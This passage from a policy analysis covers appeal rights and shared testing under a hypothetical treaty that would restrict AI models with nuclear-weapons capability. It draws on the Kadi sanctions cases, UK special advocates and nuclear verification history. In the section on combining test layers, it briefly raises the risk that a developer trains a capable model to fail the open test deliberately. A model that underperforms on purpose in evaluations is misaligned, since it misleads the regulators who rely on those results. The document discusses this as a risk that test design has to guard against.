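- The court can ask for the evidence, and secrecy is no valid objection to showing it to the judges. If the authority cannot or will not produce it, they decide on what they have.
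- If security really does prevent disclosure to the person, the judges must ask how far the person's inability to reply weakens the evidence.

The UN committee had given five reasons for listing Kadi. One alleged that he had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The judges found this too vague because it did not identify the firms, the dates or the extremists. They considered the other four specific enough to answer, and one well-supported reason would have been enough to keep him on the list. But Kadi had answered the four in detail, and the authorities had produced no evidence for them. The judges added that a hiring decision from 1992 might conceivably have justified listing him in 2002, but could not by itself justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

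The Kadi judgments concerned a person's human rights, which governments do not have, so they do not transfer directly to a dispute between states over a coverage decision. They matter more for the universities, which could sue in a domestic court if their government banned the model to comply with the treaty. The government might have only the technical body's short summary to show the judges. A court that followed the Kadi rules could strike down the ban and leave the country in breach of the treaty. Supporters of a secret test therefore have a practical reason to want a good appeal procedure.

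### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in 2009, the year after the first judgment, to review requests for removal from the list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the petitioner and makes a recommendation to the sanctions committee. Kadi's lawyers applied in November 2011, according to Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi is de-listed by the UN Al Qaeda Sanctions Committee*. The committee removed his name eleven months later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012). He was therefore already off the UN list when he won in court the second time.

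By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases after the full process, granting 71 and refusing 31, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). That is a high success rate for a review based partly on secret evidence. But the Ombudsperson asks whether a person belongs on the list now, not whether the original decision was right, so the figure doesn't show that 71 listings were mistaken. People with hopeless cases may also not apply, which would raise the rate.

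The Ombudsperson's office had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, and one made for a particular case. The Ombudsperson prefers standing arrangements because the two sides can settle, before a case with strict deadlines begins, what may appear in a report. Since June 2024, petitioners have been entitled to the full report, with only security-sensitive passages blacked out, rather than the summary they used to get.

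The process still depends heavily on governments' cooperation. In the two cases that finished between March and September 2024, which took 13 and 14 months, seven states never answered the Ombudsperson's requests. The Ombudsperson also complained that the office lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, which administers it. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* notes that the office's current mandate runs until June 2027, so the Security Council regularly decides whether to keep the office that reviews its own committee's list.

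In 2013 the European judges held that the UN procedure, even after improvements, did not guarantee effective judicial protection. Kadi had argued that the Ombudsperson's recommendations were not binding, and that any committee member could refer one to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would let those five, who would probably write the test, block an appeal against it.

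### Security-cleared advocates

British courts sometimes consider secret evidence in closed hearings, which exclude the person concerned and that person's own lawyers. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, attends instead. The advocate can argue that the government should disclose more and challenge the evidence that stays secret. Parliament introduced the system in 1997 for immigration and deportation cases involving national security, after Britain lost the Chahal case at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2013 Parliament extended closed hearings to civil claims more generally.

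The main criticism is that advocates normally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent once they have read the secret material. A suspicious meeting may have an innocent explanation that only that person could give. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that an advocate cannot be useful if the person knows too little about the allegations to give instructions, and Britain's highest court adopted the same principle that year. In 2011 many of the advocates told the government that the system was inherently unfair. Among other problems, they had no practical way to call their own expert witnesses.

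The lack of experts would be even more serious in an appeal about an AI test on nuclear weapons. A barrister can notice that an informant's stories conflict, but cannot tell whether a question about bomb design is any good. The releasing state's advocate would need to be a weapons scientist or have one to consult.

The ban on communication would probably do less damage, because the universities could hand over most of what they know in advance. Suppose an advocate reads a question and suspects that the model memorised the answer from its training data. Asking the universities would reveal the subject of the question. If they had already supplied a searchable copy of the data, the advocate could check without asking them.

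### A possible appeal procedure

These precedents can be combined into a procedure for the universities' model. No treaty draft contains it, and the deadlines are only illustrative.

| Step | Time after the ruling | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of reasons | 5 days | The technical body |
| Retest | 30 days | New testers, with an observer from the releasing state |
| Decision on the appeal | 60 days | A panel that can read the test |
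| Expiry, unless renewed | 12 months | The technical body |

Critics could object that disclosure would leak hazardous information, or that delay would leave a dangerous model in use. Suspending the model during the appeal would address much of the second concern. The universities would stop distributing the model and put off training its successor until the panel decided, much as the European court let governments freeze money before explaining why. The burden of delay would then fall mostly on the universities. A suspension would not stop people who had already downloaded the model from using it, but neither would an immediate final ruling. The treaty should probably allow only one such suspension per model, because otherwise a competitor's government could keep the model off the market with a series of weak cases.

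The summary of reasons should give the type of test, the kind of attacker it assumes, the score, the number of runs and any changes the testers made to the model. A summary that said only "reached the threshold on a nuclear test" would be too vague for the universities to answer, as the allegation about unnamed Albanian firms was for Kadi. But a leak is more dangerous when the model is open, because anyone with a copy would know what to ask it if the summary identified the problems it had solved. The technical body could report scores only for broad stages of weapon-making, and give the releasing state's government a fuller version in confidence.

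A retest adds little risk of a leak, because the testers already have the model and can run it on their own premises. It can also correct many errors. The model in the earlier example, which has a 70 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, would reach a threshold of 75 by luck in about 16 per cent of single runs, but the average of five independent runs would reach it less than 1 per cent of the time. An automated test might take only days to repeat. A trial with human participants could easily take longer than the 30 days allowed, so the parties would have to accept a longer suspension or a quicker kind of test. Repeating a bad test would not make it measure the right thing, so the state also needs a panel that can read the test.

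The panel would need members whose nationality and clearances both sides accept. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for surprise inspections, under which the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The releasing state would have its own cleared advocate at the hearing, and the panel would see both the questions and the register of tested models. Every extra reader increases the chance of a leak, but three panel members and one advocate would add few people to those who already know the test.

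If the state that wrote the test refuses to show the panel some questions, the panel could treat the model as having failed them, which adapts the European court's rule on unsupported reasons. At a threshold of 75, a model that scored 80 out of 100 would still be covered if the state withheld five questions the model had answered correctly, but not if it withheld six. This gives the state a reason to cooperate. However, a dangerous model could escape coverage because a government would not show six questions to four people, and many governments would find that outcome intolerable for nuclear weapons. The treaty could reduce that risk by letting the state replace the withheld questions with ones it was willing to show.

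The panel would also need a rule on the burden of proof. The technical body should have to justify its ruling, because it has the evidence and the universities cannot disprove the result of a test they can't read. Someone who worries most about catastrophe could argue that the universities should instead have to prove their model safe, because a mistake might be irreversible. The standard the technical body has to meet could still be fairly low. The Ombudsperson looks for a reasonable and credible basis for keeping somebody on the list, and a similar standard would let the panel uphold a ruling without being sure it was right. In the earlier illustration, the state was 47 per cent confident that the model was dangerous after a verdict from one possibly biased author. That would fail a "more likely than not" standard but might pass this one.

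The ruling should then expire after a year unless the technical body tests the model again, and renewal should require stronger evidence than the first decision did. The court's treatment of the 1992 evidence against Kadi supports this. An expiry date would not always help the universities, because better ways to draw out answers might make the model more dangerous than it was at first. Finke, who considers time limits for a treaty's restrictions as a whole, likes them because everyone can tell when the restrictions have ended and because many treaties have used such limits. But he warns that developers could use the last months to prepare, and that interest groups would know exactly when to lobby.

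Expiry also brings back the problem of delay, since a dangerous model could be released by default if its retest is late. The treaty could allow one extension of three months, the limit the European court put on the freeze in 2008. Renewal would require new questions if the old ones might have leaked, adding work for the few people able to write them.

### Rights of challenge in the draft agreement

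The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues moves much faster than the UN does. Under Article XI, a member concerned about how another member is carrying out the agreement notifies it, and the notified member must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If this fails, the complaining member can ask the executive council for help. The council can hold closed technical sessions and must provide "appropriate information", a phrase the draft does not define.

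The draft calls for speed because Article XII lets members take "protective actions" against a state that seems to be developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These can include sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues hope that members will wait for a ruling before they act. A 60-day appeal could be dangerously slow in such a dispute, so the parties might have to reserve it for models whose developers have already stopped training.

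Article XI is designed for complaints about other members. It also allows concerns about the agreement's implementation in general, but it gives states no procedure for disputing an order from the technical body. A pause over "worrisome" capabilities lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. The draft does not require a statement of reasons, a retest or an expiry date. The draft's commentary notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Article XI is partly based, encourages members to take some disputes to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI mentions no court.

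The state's best hope would be an American or Chinese veto, which could lift a pause within days. A state that can persuade neither country to use its veto has no such remedy, however good its evidence. Because the council's own decisions require both countries' votes, either could also block a finding that it had itself broken the agreement.

A state that wants to leave the treaty must give twelve months' notice, although Finke recommends four months for a similar agreement. During the notice period it must surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. If it stays, it can suggest amendments, which the council may ignore, or raise its complaint at a review conference, held every three years.

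## Contributing to the tests without holding the secrets

The releasing state would know better what to contest, and might have less to contest, if its own scientists had helped make the test. States without nuclear weapons have worked with nuclear powers on sensitive technical problems since the 1970s. They helped design the network that detects nuclear explosions, rehearsed inspecting warheads, and studied which reactor fuels bring a country closer to a bomb. They had the most influence where the work needed no weapons secrets.

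### Detecting nuclear explosions

If a nuclear explosion is deep enough underground, distant instruments can detect it only by the way it shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. Governments that wanted to ban nuclear tests therefore needed to know how often seismologists would confuse the two. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, the Soviet side estimated that about 20 ambiguous tremors a year would need on-site inspection, while the American side estimated 100, according to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025). The lower figure suited the Soviet Union, which did not want foreign inspectors.

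Eighteen years later the superpowers still disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban. Sweden proposed a technical group to make at least partial progress (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019). Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, had concluded that occasional meetings of experts would achieve nothing. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a worldwide monitoring system.

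Scientists from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions of the Group of Scientific Experts, which studied how to detect nuclear tests from seismic recordings. The NPT recognises only three of those countries as nuclear-weapon states. Swedes chaired the group, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. The group adopted its third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) by consensus, drawing on more than 200 papers from national teams. The report proposed a network of more than 50 stations. Each station would quickly send a few measurements of every tremor it recorded, and would supply the full recording if a government asked for it. International data centres would then combine the results.

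The group tested its ideas in three global trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Up to four centres analysed the data in the first two. They were in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, so Australia and Sweden did the same work as the superpowers. More than 50 countries took part in the third trial. When negotiations on a test ban began in 1994, the diplomats relied heavily on what the group had learned.

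The UN adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 by 158 votes to three. It is still not in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

As Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recount in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, the United States paid for a large array of seismic instruments in Norway from 1968, because the rock there was good for recording Soviet explosions. After the United States reduced the array's size in 1976, Norwegian and American scientists developed a much smaller design, which other countries copied. A country whose contribution depends on foreign funding can lose that funding, but Norway kept the expertise it had gained.

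The seismologists did not decide whether there would be a ban. The treaty leaves it to member states, not its secretariat, to judge who has broken it. They can use their own intelligence as well as the shared data, so a country with spy satellites still knows more than one without them. Norway has its own centre, which advises its government in more detail than the secretariat's mandate allows.

An AI test would be harder to share than seismic monitoring. A seismologist can record a nuclear explosion without knowing how the bomb works, and natural earthquakes provided most of the practice data for the trials. People who test an AI's nuclear weapons ability have no equally harmless supply of practice cases. The seismic precedent applies much better to the parts of an AI test that outsiders can write, and to pointing out what the test leaves out. In 1984 the group complained that most good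 stations were in the northern hemisphere and that Africa and South America needed more. An AI test written mainly in Europe and North America might likewise overlook a smuggling route through ports where its writers had never worked.

### Rehearsing the inspection of warheads

From 2007, scientists from several Norwegian laboratories worked with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads, on how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead. The two countries' 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes this as the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to collaborate on such research.

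Britain and Norway began by swapping roles. The UK government (2010) reported on exercises at a mock-up facility in Norway, where the Norwegians played a nuclear power and the British played the inspectors. In December 2010 the Norwegians inspected a building at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Although Britain did not use the building for dismantling warheads, the hosts provided no building plans and restricted the inspectors' movements, so the inspectors could not identify the routes by which somebody might divert material. The hosts also refused to explain how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work. They left without a clear idea of how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantling of a warhead.

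The two countries had more success with an instrument that measures plutonium and shows only whether it passes or fails, so the inspector never learns the exact mixture. A sample passes if its ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold both sides have agreed on. Norwegian and British scientists designed the instrument together from ordinary electronic parts. They tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and later published the design. It was a research tool and was not ready for use in inspections.

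Engineers from non-nuclear states could help build the software for a secret AI test, while the weapons scientists kept the questions and answers to themselves. The non-nuclear governments would then have confidence in the software, but not in the questions.

Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, is sceptical about how much Britain was offering Norway. Britain had been cooperating privately with the United States since 2000, and that work went much further. In 2011 the two countries monitored the dismantling of a realistic mock-up, with real fissile material, in a working British weapons facility. Plant estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on this research, when its nuclear programme was due to cost more than £40 billion over ten years. He thinks the Norwegian partnership was valuable early on mainly because it existed.

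According to Plant, the 2010 exercise convinced the Norwegians that the British concerns about security were genuine. This was probably partly because they understood the problem better and partly because their hosts had made a good case for telling them little.

In 2017 Sweden and the United States joined them for a two-week exercise at a former nuclear weapons base in England, the first time American officials had done such research with non-nuclear states. The four governments published no detailed report. They had promised a "model verification protocol", but by 2018 they were offering only "model verification strategies". Plant wonders whether Britain and the United States found the weaker wording more comfortable.

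### Studying the nuclear fuel cycle

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation was much larger. President Carter proposed it in 1977, during the dispute over whether countries should recycle plutonium from power stations. It began that October with 40 countries and ended in February 1980 with 66. Skjoldebrand, in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, counts 134 meetings of its eight working groups. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980) reports that only 46 of the countries supplied experts to the groups.

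Countries without nuclear weapons held most of the 22 chairs. Egypt, Canada and India chaired the group on fuel supply, and Iran was one of three countries that chaired the group on enrichment. Japan and Britain chaired the group on reprocessing, although both had a commercial interest in it. All participants could contribute on an equal footing, according to the European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980).

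Treating everyone equally was easier because so little depended on the result. The participants had agreed that the study was not a negotiation and that its findings would bind nobody. The final reports contain no dissenting views or policy recommendations.

Even so, the study's findings went against the hopes of its sponsor, the United States, which had expected new kinds of fuel cycle to make it harder to turn a power programme into a weapons programme. The working groups concluded that technical changes could help only to a limited extent, and that no single fuel cycle was best for every country. The European Commission was pleased, since it had supported reprocessing all along.

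American policy hardly changed. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the American ambassador told the final conference that no one should assume his country agreed with every statement in the report. He added that the United States still believed it could put off a "plutonium economy". The European Commission still worried that some governments would unilaterally disrupt nuclear trade. The plutonium mixture in the 1962 American bomb test also stayed secret, so the experts on reprocessing had to work without one of the main pieces of evidence.

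### Governments testing AI together

Ten governments and institutions already compare their methods for testing AI. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain coordinates the network. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China, Russia and India are not members.

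The network has run three joint exercises. The second, published in February 2025, measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Kenya was among the other participants, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third, published that July, concerned AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute lists nine participants, every current member except the United States.

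The exercises were meant more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models. In San Diego the members reached a preliminary consensus on good practice in automated tests, and they published a best-practice document in 2026. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses the American testing centre CAISI, wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but the other members should remember it when they adopt American methods.

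Kenya and Singapore have practised the same kind of testing as two nuclear-weapon states, although the network cannot restrict a model and neither 2025 exercise was about weapon design. A treaty could build its less sensitive tests on that work.

The European Union has a large market but no nuclear weapons, although France has them. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks themselves, and the accompanying code of practice includes CBRN risks. The Commission can also evaluate models and appoint independent experts. In 2025 it invited contractors to bid for work that included CBRN testing. Hiring contractors suits biology, where private groups already write good tests. But the Commission could not get a test based on French or American bomb designs this way, because no contractor could legally sell them.

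#### The UN and India

The UN has far more members than the network but does no testing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research for governments. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026.

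Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, points out that the Dialogue had competition within two weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded standards body based in the United States, and President Xi had announced a Chinese-led organisation aimed at developing countries. Schoemaker worries that governments with few AI experts will only be able to choose which bloc to join. The UN panel could help them by publishing advice on which open tests are sound.

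Some Indian commentators think their country should not wait for an invitation. The Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that without one, other countries will define AI safety for the developing world. The newspaper's earlier article *The door is open* (2026) urged India to influence AI safety through legislation.

The history of the seismologists supports setting up a new institute, even though good testers may be scarce and it might spend its first years repeating British work. Norway could contribute to the test-ban negotiations because it already had a laboratory and experienced staff when they began. India, unusually, also has weapons scientists who could judge a question about bomb design, so it is held back less by a lack of knowledge than by the lack of a place among the testers.

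### A test with two layers

An AI treaty could give states without weapons secrets a larger role by splitting its test of AI models' nuclear weapons capabilities into two parts. The open part would cover everything that doesn't require weapons secrets, and any member could write questions for it and check other members' questions. Weapons scientists from rival states would write a small secret part on bomb design. No published treaty draft contains this arrangement.

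For the universities' model, Japanese reactor engineers might write questions on handling nuclear material, and South African customs officers might write some on smuggling. Laboratories on four continents could then run the open layer separately, as the seismologists' data centres did with their recordings. If one laboratory got a very different result from the others, everybody could look for the reason.

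"Open" here means open to the member states. Developers should still not see the questions in advance. With so many governments involved, some questions would leak, so the test writers would have to replace questions often.

#### Rules for combining the layers

The treaty also needs a rule for combining two results into one coverage decision. As a hypothetical example, suppose the technical body tests 1,000 models, 300 dangerous and 700 safe, and the open layer sorts them into three groups.

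| Open result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly high | 150 | 35 |
| Borderline | 120 | 175 |
| Clearly low | 30 | 490 |

Suppose also that an honest secret layer flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones in each group. The next table compares six rules. "Either layer" covers a model if its open result is clearly high or the secret layer flags it, and "both layers" requires both. Under the last rule, the treaty covers every model with a clearly high open result and none with a clearly low one, and the secret layer settles only the borderline cases. The last two columns show the damage if the states that write the secret layer cheat by flagging every model or none.

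| Rule | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | False alarms if the secret layer flags every model | Dangerous models missed if it flags none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open layer alone, clearly high only | 150 | 35 | 35 | 150 |
| Open layer alone, borderline included | 30 | 210 | 210 | 30 |
| Secret layer alone | 30 | 70 | 700 | 300 |
| Either layer | 15 | 102 | 700 | 150 |
| Both layers | 165 | 4 | 35 | 300 |
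| Secret layer for borderline cases | 42 | 53 | 210 | 150 |

Under two of these rules, the secret layer cannot bring a model under the treaty by itself. Requiring both layers is the safer of the two for developers, with only four false alarms, but it misses more than half of the dangerous models and allows dishonest authors to exempt any model they want. Using the secret layer only for borderline cases looks like a better compromise.

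Compared with the "either layer" rule, that compromise misses 27 more dangerous models but raises about 49 fewer false alarms. Those 27 models can help design a bomb but do badly on ordinary nuclear questions. Such models may be rarer in reality than in this example, since a model that can work out classified facts probably knows a good deal of unclassified physics. However, a developer could train a knowledgeable model to fail the open layer, and this rule gives developers a strong reason to do so. Testers would therefore need fresh questions and the freedom to retrain the model.

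Somebody who worries most about a nuclear attack could reasonably prefer the "either layer" rule. In this example, it causes fewer than two extra false alarms for each extra dangerous model it catches. If only 30 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, it would cause about 25 for each one, which might still seem acceptable if it prevented one bomb.

False alarms become more common if the secret layer's author may be dishonest. If there is a 40 per cent chance that an author flags every model, as in the earlier illustration, and 300 of the thousand models are dangerous, the "either layer" rule would produce about 341 false alarms on average, and the borderline rule about 116. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on how much the members trust the weapons scientists, and agreement between rivals would make the "either layer" rule easier to accept.

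As a compromise, the treaty could let the technical body suspend a model for 60 days if the secret layer flagged it despite a clearly low open result. The body could ask the open laboratories to test the model again with new questions, and tell them which broad stage of weapon-making to concentrate on. If they found nothing, the suspension would end. In the example, this would temporarily suspend about 49 safe models as well as the 27 dangerous ones, and the retests would still miss some of the 27.

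The borderline rule has another advantage for states without secrets: compared with an open test that also covers borderline models, the secret layer can only release models from the treaty. This cuts false alarms from 210 to 53 but misses an additional 12 dangerous models. The states that write the secret tests could still abuse the rule by releasing their own borderline models from the treaty and keeping other countries' models under it. Members would need a public register of results to notice this.

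### Participation without a vote

The main objection is that states without secrets might write hundreds of questions and still have no vote on the thresholds, which is the decision that matters. The secret-holding states could then cite the other states' participation as proof that the test is fair.

Plant similarly thinks that, in warhead inspections, the Nordic countries would want to avoid "being used as diplomatic cover" by nuclear powers that do not share their aims. He suggests that they could make their cooperation depend on practical steps by Britain. Schoemaker asks of the competing plans for AI, "whose architecture do I legitimate through alignment?" A country with a small technical staff may find it hard to refuse any of these plans.

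The nuclear cases do not fully support the objection. The fuel cycle study gave its participants no power over American policy, but it did not endorse the American position either, as a government looking for easy approval would have wanted. Sweden and Norway gained a monitoring system that they had largely designed and could use themselves. The objection fits the British exercises better, because Norway had no control over what its hosts disclosed or what they did with the results.

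Participation is therefore more useful when participants can publish their own findings, including disagreements. The fuel cycle study would have been more informative with a few dissenting chapters. In an AI treaty, each state should be free to publish its overall results from the open layer, even if the questions remain confidential.

A state without weapons secrets also needs a vote on the thresholds, which it can cast without knowing any. Under the borderline rule, a model is always covered if its open result is above the upper threshold and never covered if it is below the lower one. Whoever sets the thresholds decides how much power the secret layer has. If the secret-holding states could move them far enough apart, every model would count as borderline and the secret layer would decide every case. States without secrets would be wise to settle how the treaty sets both thresholds before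 they write any questions.
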